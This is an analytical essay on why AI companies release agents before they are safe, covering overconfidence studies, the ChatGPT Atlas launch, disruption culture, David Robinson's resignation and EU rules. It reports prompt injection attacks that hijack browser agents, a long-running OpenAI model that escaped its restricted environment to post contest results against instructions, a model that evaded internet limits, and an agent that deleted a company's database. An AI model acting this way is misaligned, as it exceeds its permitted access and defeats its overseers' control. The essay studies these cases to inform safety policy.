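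The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Across 246 tasks, AI increased it by 19% (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterward, they still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%.

The developers could usually tell which tasks would take long, with or without AI. They were also selective about what the tools produced, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They noticed individual errors but misjudged the overall effect, perhaps because they did not add up the time they spent writing requests, waiting for answers and repairing the results.

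Outside experts made worse predictions. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the outcome. On average, the economists expected AI to reduce the time needed by 39% and the specialists by 38%.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown itself. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the projects were unusually large and had strict quality rules. Better tools have also appeared since then. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. METR (2026) reported in February that both confidence intervals include zero.

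METR considers these newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025.

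People's own estimates have risen much further. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them about three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they remembered the earlier experiment. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the amount of code produced at Anthropic to estimate that AI agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

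The claim that AI slows experts down may therefore be out of date. The more lasting result is that people who had used a tool for weeks misjudged its effect on their own work by about 39 percentage points, and using it hardly changed their minds. A developer whose staff use its agent every day could be just as wrong about how well the agent works.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

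The jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out under the article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one.

A later forecast had the same problem with a different measure. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length again measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

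Not everyone errs in this direction. A review on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that its author's predictions for 2025 slightly overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

A company that expects its next model to be only a little better may strengthen its safeguards only a little. That would be the second kind of mistake, underrating what an agent can do. However, the forecasts concern skills that developers were trying to improve, and a wrong forecast does little harm if the company tests the finished model properly. Unintended abilities are a greater danger because nobody may think to test for them.

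The programmers overestimated their current tools, while the forecasters underestimated later models. General enthusiasm for AI cannot explain both errors. It seems more likely that people judge fast-changing technology poorly and can err in either direction.

Neither study looked at decisions to release a product. The programmers estimated how much time they would save, the forecasters predicted test scores, and nobody stood to profit from a particular answer. A launch team has to judge whether an agent is safe enough to sell. That is harder because serious accidents are rare, but the team can also consult test results and ask colleagues to look for faults. The studies make overconfidence among developers plausible, but they don't show that it has ever led to an earlier release.

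### Browser agents: a danger known in advance

Developers often know that a product is dangerous and release it anyway. If most early releases happen this way, overconfidence explains little, and better tests would mainly confirm what developers already know. Browser agents are a good way to check this because OpenAI publicly described the main danger when it launched one.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser, on 21 October 2025. In its agent mode, the AI reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. This exposes the user to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails, and one of them could contain an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger.

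The day after the launch, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, listed the company's precautions but called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison had complained that the launch announcement included too little about the problem, and he welcomed the new detail in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). But OpenAI had already warned in the announcement that its efforts "don't eliminate every risk", in a passage Willison quoted on launch day.

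Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google document could manipulate the agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had earlier found a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. It now warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks, according to Fortune (2025). In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) went further than Stuckey and called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

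These statements are strong evidence that OpenAI knew before the launch that attackers could take over its agent, and decided that the benefits justified the risk. Stuckey's statement is stronger evidence than the general warnings in a prospectus because he named the attack and described defences that the company had built against it.

OpenAI could still have underestimated the danger. In the December post, it described an AI system it had trained to attack its own browser agent. This attacker found methods that had not appeared in tests by human experts or in outside reports, and could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist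 the newly found attacks. The company had therefore known what kind of attack to expect, but not all the forms it could take.

OpenAI may also have relied too much on its users. It advises them to stay logged out of their accounts where possible, give the agent narrow instructions and check carefully before approving a purchase or an email. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants used AI to label data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Users may be just as careless with a browser agent's approval prompts, so OpenAI may be overconfident about this defence even though it has been frank about the threat.

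Accepting a known risk does not make the release of Atlas rushed. If nobody can ever fully solve prompt injection, a company that waited for a solution would never release a browser agent. A careful company would wait only for work that reduced the danger enough to justify the delay. The automated attacker might have been worth waiting for, since it led to real improvements two months after the launch. But that depends on whether OpenAI could have had it ready sooner, and on how much harm users would have avoided in the meantime.

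### Different remedies

In the earlier invented example, a company gives up $50 million by spending a month on testing, which would cut the probability of a $20 billion accident by 1 percentage point. Suppose its managers are overconfident and believe testing would cut the probability by only 0.2 points. The table shows how much they think the company would save by waiting.

| | The company bears 10% of the loss | The company bears 50% of the loss |
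|---|---|---|
| It believes testing cuts the risk by 0.2 points | $4 million: it releases | $20 million: it releases |
| It knows testing cuts the risk by 1 point | $20 million: it releases | $100 million: it waits |

With these numbers, the company waits only if it has better information and also faces heavier liability. With better information alone, it still bears too little of the loss, and with heavier liability alone, management still thinks an accident too unlikely. A binding rule against release before the test would make the company wait in all four cases, if the regulator knew which test to require.

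To correct overconfidence, a company can test its agent on longer jobs, run each job several times and invite outsiders to look for failures. It can also ask staff to write down the failure rate they expect before they see the results, which would show them how good their judgement is. None of this would stop a company that knows the risk and accepts it. That company needs a reason to act, such as liability or the loss of customers. Publishing test results could help in both cases, because staff would have to face the figures and buyers could respond to them.

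Some companies may prefer not to know about problems with their tools, because a bad test result could delay a launch or help someone who later sues them. Heavier liability could therefore lead to less testing, unless the law also penalises companies for failing to test.

Internal documents from before the release could show whether a company was overconfident or had accepted the risk. Its public statements cannot reliably show this. For Atlas, the most useful documents would be the last test results before launch, any estimate of how often attacks would succeed in real use, the list of known attacks OpenAI had not yet fixed, and a record of who argued for or against the October date. Plans for the automated attacker would show whether the company knew a better test was coming.

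The estimate matters most, but only in combination with the test results. Suppose that 1 attack in 100 succeeded in the final tests. If OpenAI's staff expected about the same rate in real use, they knowingly accepted the risk. If they expected 1 in 10,000 and had no good reason for the difference, they were overconfident. If thorough tests had also shown 1 in 10,000 but the true rate was 1 in 100, they were wrong but not overconfident, because the evidence they had supported their estimate. If they made no estimate, they may have felt too sure to need one or preferred not to know, and investigators would have to ask them which.

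## The culture of disruption and the case for learning by release

Whether a launch team writes down an expected failure rate depends partly on what its colleagues respect. The cultural explanation of early release is that people in parts of the technology industry gain status by moving fast and breaking rules, so others see caution as weakness. An engineer who asks for another month of testing then looks timid, even if the month would cost the company little.

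### Where the idea comes from

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known statement of disruption culture in his 2012 letter to Facebook's future shareholders. He quoted a saying used at the company, "Move fast and break things", and explained that people who never break anything are probably moving too slowly. Much of what Facebook's engineers broke was software they could repair quickly. In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced the motto with a promise to move fast with stable infrastructure, because fixing bugs had been slowing the company down.

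The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described a bolder version in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), which is about companies that need to change the law for their business to succeed. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and grows until banning it would anger too many voters. Airbnb, for example, signed up hosts in cities that restricted short-term rentals. Developers of AI agents have had fewer rules to break, but a company that is already large when lawmakers start writing rules has more influence over those rules.

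In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the enemies of progress. He also claims that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Delay can hurt people who would have benefited from a product, but Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to profit if readers agree with him.

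These texts show that influential people have praised speed in public. They don't show that anyone released an agent early because of it.

### Three ways culture could matter apart from money

One way disruption culture can lead to early release is through hiring and funding. If investors and recruiters prefer people who sound certain and have ignored obstacles before, a company fills up with staff who expect to solve problems as they arise. Few of them will have worked in a field where a single mistake can kill people.

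Culture can also determine whether a team has to justify launching a product or delaying it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a serious fault, and another month of testing would show whether it does. A company that requires staff to show that a product is safe before launching it would wait, while one that requires them to show that it is dangerous before delaying it would launch. Both companies could have the same rivals and the same estimate of the risk, so neither competition nor overconfidence would explain the difference.

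Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, saw such a shift in a statement the company published in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The statement discusses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (thezvi) quotes a version that calls this caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of such systems, while the current version uses the milder word "outsized".

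Finally, culture affects whether anyone listens to people who object. If managers treat a warning as disloyalty, or thank the person and launch anyway, staff learn to keep quiet. The next launch team may then hear no objections and conclude there is nothing to worry about.

### The defence of iterative deployment

OpenAI's defenders would say that its early releases come from a theory of safety, not bravado. OpenAI sets out the theory in *How we think about safety and alignment*, the statement Brundage criticised. The company used to expect a sudden jump from weak systems to world-changing ones, in which case developers would have been able to practise for the jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one.

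Release is supposed to reveal faults and kinds of misuse that testers did not think of, and to let people get used to AI gradually. OpenAI has also written that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems and that those affected should have a say in how AI develops. People can judge a technology better once they have used it, but a release also commits them to some of its effects before they have had their say.

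OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. Instead of releasing such a model to the public, OpenAI says it might test it in a controlled setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model produces.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example involving an agent, a model built to work alone for very long periods that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored it. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post the results of a programming contest only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post them publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

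OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long jobs, and that training them to retain instructions better also improved their behaviour. It also added a monitor that follows a whole job instead of judging each action separately, since a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a forbidden result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

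This is good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have found them otherwise, because longer tests before it gave the model to staff might have revealed them too. All the evidence comes from OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion in the same month shows that OpenAI had not secured every place where it ran agents.

Companies also have commercial reasons to like this theory. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, the company's president, told Kantrowitz that OpenAI now needs feedback from real work to develop its technology further. Engineers who learn about safety from a release also learn what customers will pay for, and the company earns revenue in the meantime. The safety argument may still be right, but OpenAI would have reason to release early even if it were wrong.

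### Robinson's objection

David Robinson led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and resigned after three and a half years. He had helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his decision in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

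Robinson agrees that learning by release worked for chatbots. But in WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said that agents need far more rigour and redundancy than even a few months earlier because they take actions in the world. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote in his essay that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. Learning by release also depends on being able to try again, which may not be possible after an irreversible failure.

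Robinson's examples come from OpenAI's disclosures. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company improved its security, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. According to Globes, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically as it should have. Robinson adds that Anthropic mistakenly disabled some of its safeguards through wrong settings. He blames a fast-moving working environment more than any one company.

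He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI says it already takes this approach. Its 2025 statement cites aerospace and nuclear power as models for layered defences, all of which would have to fail for an accident to happen.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail independently. In a hypothetical example, an agent has three safeguards that each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, one in 8,000 dangerous actions gets past all three (0.05³). But if a single wrong setting disables all three 1% of the time, about one in 100 gets through. A fourth safeguard that depends on the same setting would hardly help. Engineers in older industries spend much of their time looking for such shared weaknesses. Robinson says that, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues had professional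 experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or financial systems safe.

The comparison with older industries also partly supports OpenAI's position. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power learned many of their methods from disasters. An AI developer can borrow these methods without repeating the disasters, but nobody has decades of accident records for AI agents. Robinson therefore also calls for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

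Robinson traces the problem to confidence. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as saying that the moment needs humility, which "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". If he is right, disruption culture and overconfidence are partly the same cause, because the industry promotes people for a trait that leads them to underestimate danger.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that OpenAI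 holds models back, but the Hugging Face intrusion counts against the claim that it can safely manage its models, at least in July. In its reply, OpenAI did not address Robinson's point about who works at the company and how little time they have.

### Which harms a company can undo

Robinson's argument is strongest where nobody can repair the damage. The table compares three cases with two of the dangers he describes.

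| Harm | What someone can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users. | OpenAI can withdraw the update. | Anything that users have already done on its advice. |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database. | Railway can restore the data from its backups. | The outage, and the trouble it caused customers. |
| An agent publishes OpenAI's contest result. | OpenAI can close the posting. | Other people's knowledge of the result. |
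| Agents attack a hospital's computers. | The hospital can rebuild its systems. | Harm to patients whose treatment it had to delay. |
| Developers permanently lose control of an AI system. | By definition, nobody can regain control. | All the harm the system goes on to do. |

Chatbots can also do permanent harm, for instance by giving bad medical advice, so the line between chatbots and agents is less sharp than Robinson suggests. But an agent can do permanent harm without a person acting on its words, and in the PocketOS case the damage took only seconds.

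The contest posting is a harmless example of how hard publication is to reverse. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A private medical file or instructions for a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

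A limited release reduces the damage from a fault but may not prevent the worst of it. Suppose a fault would cause five failures in a limited release before engineers repaired it, and 5,000 in a wide one. If each failure costs $10,000 to fix, the limited release costs $50,000 instead of $50 million. Now suppose that each failure also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion accident. The expected loss from the limited release then rises by about $100 million. A wide release would still be much worse, because it would almost certainly cause such an accident, but more testing in a sealed environment might find the same fault for far less than $100 million.

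A release stays limited only if the agent stays within the limits set for it. OpenAI restricted its long-running model to staff, and the model still posted something on the public internet. A company can control the size of a chatbot experiment by choosing the number of users, but when an agent is good at escaping, the size also depends on the safeguards that the company is trying to test.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures warn of large ones. If agents misbehave in minor ways before they do anything catastrophic, a company that watches closely can learn in time, as OpenAI expects. Robinson fears that a capable agent may behave well under observation and badly elsewhere, so that early releases look safe until the first serious accident. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

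For now, OpenAI's argument is stronger when mistakes are easy to reverse, while Robinson's is stronger when agents can reach other people's systems. A company could act on both arguments by releasing an agent widely for drafting documents but withholding its ability to delete data, publish material or run code on outside computers.

### How far to trust people who leave

Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he says the pace of launches left him and his colleagues little time to consider such changes, let alone make them. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026).

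Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked because he helped prepare the safety report for each one. But he is not an engineer, so he is a better witness to schedules and meetings than to what the models can do. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* finds him more credible because he came from outside Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI sceptical of both the promises and the predictions of doom. Its writer also suspects that he had absorbed some of the company's assumptions after three years there.

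Some readers doubt the motives of people who resign publicly. One demanded that they disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed in, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention and that he says the decision to speak was his own. Wealth may make it easier to speak out, but it does not make what someone says less true. Employees who stay also have a financial interest, usually a larger one.

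Jan Leike made a similar complaint in May 2024, when he resigned as head of the OpenAI team studying how to keep future AI under control. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his charge that safety culture had lost out to new products. OpenAI had also publicly promised his team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. This claim is better evidence than a general impression because it could be checked against OpenAI's records.

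Sam Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when it would meet its safety standard for future releases, and that delaying them for this reason was acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike and Robinson describe similar pressure more than two years apart, before and after agents became the main product, so a single bad quarter or a personal quarrel is less likely to explain that pressure.

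Counting departures would be misleading. Tech Brew (2026) reports that a safety researcher left Anthropic in February 2026, citing pressure to set aside what mattered most, and that two days later an OpenAI researcher announced her resignation over advertising in ChatGPT. Only the first complaint might concern rushed safety work. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Without knowing what the information was, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were ordinary discipline or a warning to objectors.

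### Studies of people who raise concerns

Interviews with a wider range of staff can partly correct for the bias in accounts from those who leave. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people about efforts to build ethics into technology products. Participants struggled to get attention for ethical problems in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, which ethical work seldom produced, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

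For *It's about Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics specialists, surveying 115 people who worked with software and interviewing 21, on five continents and in many kinds of organisation. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many recognised a problem but lacked the power to fix it, because they could not afford to lose their jobs or because their employer rewarded other things.

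Both studies support the idea that companies often fail to act on objections. They offer weaker evidence on whether disruption brings status, since launch schedules, performance targets and fear of dismissal can silence people even in a company that doesn't admire rule-breaking. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to take part. Neither study measured whether a product came out earlier as a result, and both predate the wide use of AI agents.

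In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to describe when a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. He found that all four companies had visible principles and review teams, but these often had only an advisory role and little power to change strategic decisions under pressure.

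Frimpong worked alone and relied on public documents, so he could not see how launch decisions were made. He also chose companies that had experienced controversy or internal dissent, so it is unsurprising that he found conflict. Microsoft showed less conflict than Google or OpenAI, but he took this as a sign that even mature oversight remains at risk, and it is hard to see what Microsoft could have done to count against his theory. All four companies also faced strong competition, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of competition and culture. Frimpong found no open rejection of ethics and mostly blames incentives, structure and the division of authority.

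### Dissent inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including hundreds at OpenAI, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government for regulation that would slow the development of AI, Infobae reports. This is strong evidence that not everyone at AI companies despises caution, since so many people would be unlikely to sign if it meant losing all their colleagues' respect.

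The letter is weaker evidence about the people who make the decisions. Its signatories may have little influence over launch dates, and admiration for speed may be more common among managers. Most signatories could also keep working at full speed while asking for a rule that would slow everyone, as people in a collective action problem would. In September Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but Robinson describes activity inside OpenAI as still frantic. If a company's leader and hundreds of its staff say they want to go slower and the company does not slow down, admiration for speed cannot be the whole explanation.

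### Culture or incentives

That supports the rival view that culture merely reflects incentives. On this view, companies praise speed because it is profitable, and would praise patience if customers or courts rewarded it. Facebook changed its motto when fixing broken software began to slow it down, and the companies Pollman and Barry describe broke rules as part of a business plan. If this view is right, a campaign to change attitudes would achieve little until the incentives changed.

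Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* recounts that DeepMind's founders met at a safety lecture, that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was not safe enough. All three companies still pushed ahead, which Mallaby attributes to a general human willingness to accept technological risk. His interviewer mentions the thrill of discovery. Researchers might therefore hurry out of curiosity, even without any special wish for money or for the status that comes from breaking rules.

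Culture could still have an effect of its own if habits outlast the conditions that produced them. Social networks had good reason to move fast when their mistakes had minor consequences and the first to attract users could dominate the market. People who succeeded there may apply the same habits to agents, whose mistakes can be far more serious. Robinson's point about missing expertise fits this explanation. Hiring a few engineers from aviation would cost OpenAI very little compared with its spending on computing, so competitive pressure alone does not easily explain why he never met one.

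Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing companies that have the same rivals and rules but regard caution differently. Independent interviewers would have to measure these attitudes before the launches. Otherwise, researchers might call a company reckless because it released early and then use its recklessness to explain the early release. After the launches, researchers would compare how much of the planned safety work each company completed, how often objections changed a launch, and whether the staff who objected were still being promoted a year later.

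Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not separate the effects of culture from those of competition. Anthropic sells itself to businesses as a safety-minded supplier, so it might lose more customers after an accident, and its caution could come from that incentive. Researchers could instead follow one company through a change in leadership while its market stayed the same. If the new managers required proof of safety before each launch and the company then finished tests it used to skip, culture would have made a difference that competition could not explain.

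## What the absence of AI-specific standards does

A standard is an agreed written specification of what a product or process must meet. If someone outside the company has already set one, a launch team that has to justify every delay can do so more easily. An engineer who wants another month can name a test that the agent has not passed, and the manager who wants to launch has to explain why that test does not matter.

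People who complain about missing standards may mean that nobody has written down what to test and what counts as passing, that no law makes the standard binding, that no body checks whether companies comply, or that there is no penalty for those that don't. Suppose a standard requires that an agent be unable to delete backups without a person's approval. If no law or contract makes the standard binding, a vendor may ignore it. If nobody checks, the vendor may falsely claim to follow it, and if there is no penalty, it loses little when someone finds out.

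Checks and penalties work only together. In the earlier example of two companies, each was $30 million better off skipping a month of tests, whatever its rival did. A fine changes this only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds $30 million. A regulator that catches one offender in four needs fines above $120 million, and one that catches one in twenty needs them above $600 million. Without a technical standard, the regulator will catch fewer offenders because it cannot easily show that a company left out anything the law required.

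### How a gap speeds up a release

Engineers can always think of another test, so if nobody has agreed how much testing is enough, developers tend to stop when the launch date arrives. Aviation regulators accept a fault that could destroy an airliner only if it is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A standard for AI agents might, for example, require a developer to show with 95% confidence that its agent does something destructive in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. The developer would then need about 3,000 test jobs in a row without a destructive action, so a team that had run only 300 could not claim to have finished, however confident it was.

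Without a common form of evidence, developers gain less from careful testing. They choose their own tests, so buyers cannot compare one company's escape rate with another's, and a company that looks harder for faults finds more of them and looks worse. An adviser to companies writes in an Observer opinion article that companies have no shared definition of an incident or shared view of what proper oversight of agents looks like. Banks have long had common definitions, and since 2002 financial firms have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses through an association called ORX, whose banking database now holds more than a million events.

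Courts also have no settled measure of negligence for agents. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence in terms close to the release inequality. In his account, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. In the first invented example, a month of testing cost $50 million and prevented an expected loss of $200 million, so skipping it was negligent. But the injured person has to convince the court that testing would have cut the risk by about 1 percentage point. If the company's expert says 0.1 points, the expected harm falls to $20 million, which is less than the cost of testing, and the same release looks reasonable. A company that expects judges to be unsure therefore expects to pay less in damages and has less reason to delay the release.

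Finally, a careful company has no protection from a careless rival. Both companies in the example would have preferred to wait, and a rule that bound them both would have let them. Developers' own safety frameworks cannot do this, because each binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. After more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for regulation in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories did not want a pause. He said the companies want to be able to slow down later and to have a third party's support when they do.

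A purely voluntary standard would help with the first two problems and partly with the third, because a judge can consult it, but it would not protect careful companies.

### The European law that came before its standards

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the standards meant to spell out its requirements had been written. The law's strictest duties for AI systems concern "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a company whose system meets one can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

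According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It deals with how a company organises its work, so a company can meet it without keeping its agent's failure rate below any particular level.

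The missing standards then helped delay the law's high-risk duties, which were to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment cites the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

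A future rule can also lead companies to release earlier. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the law only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. A company with a recruitment agent nearly ready in November 2027 will therefore have a reason to launch it that month. The exemption may not last, because developers redesign agents often, but a company under pressure may not think that far ahead.

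Many agents will fall outside the high-risk duties. A coding agent that maintains a car rental platform's database, as at PocketOS, is not obviously doing any of the listed jobs. From December 2027, however, certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is one of the few rules that require deployers to do something before launch.

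The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones inside most agents, are further along. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. But the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, and following the code does not create the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

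Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the Commission's AI Office can now also investigate and inspect the makers of certain systems built on such models. The office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $9 million a day, enough to matter when a company is deciding whether to delay a release by a month.

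So far the Commission has asked questions, requesting more information from OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims and to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. An advisory body discussed agents in November as one possible topic for its future work.

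One new European rule does concern what an AI system does. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban applies even to a general image tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that foreseeably destroy data. Regulators would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and for that they would need something like a standard.

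### Who pays in Europe when an agent does harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including cloud software. A person who sues must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply.

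This could matter a lot for rushed releases, because the records that would show what a developer knew are usually unavailable. But a court still has to decide what a defect is. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as whether a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No law specifies how often an agent may go wrong, and people have had little time to form expectations of agents, so it is unclear what counts as a defect, just as it is unclear what counts as negligence.

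The directive also lets only individuals sue, and only for damage such as injury, harm to property or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs may have a claim, but PocketOS and SaaStr, the victims of the best-known accidents, would not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that the directive does not cover lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes. Customers therefore bear losses like the $31 that Operator spent on eggs, unless another law covers them.

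Products already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985, so here too a vendor gained by launching before the date. National governments have to write the directive into their own law. Germany was well ahead in October, while Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, which is outside the EU, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October and expects to report in late 2027.

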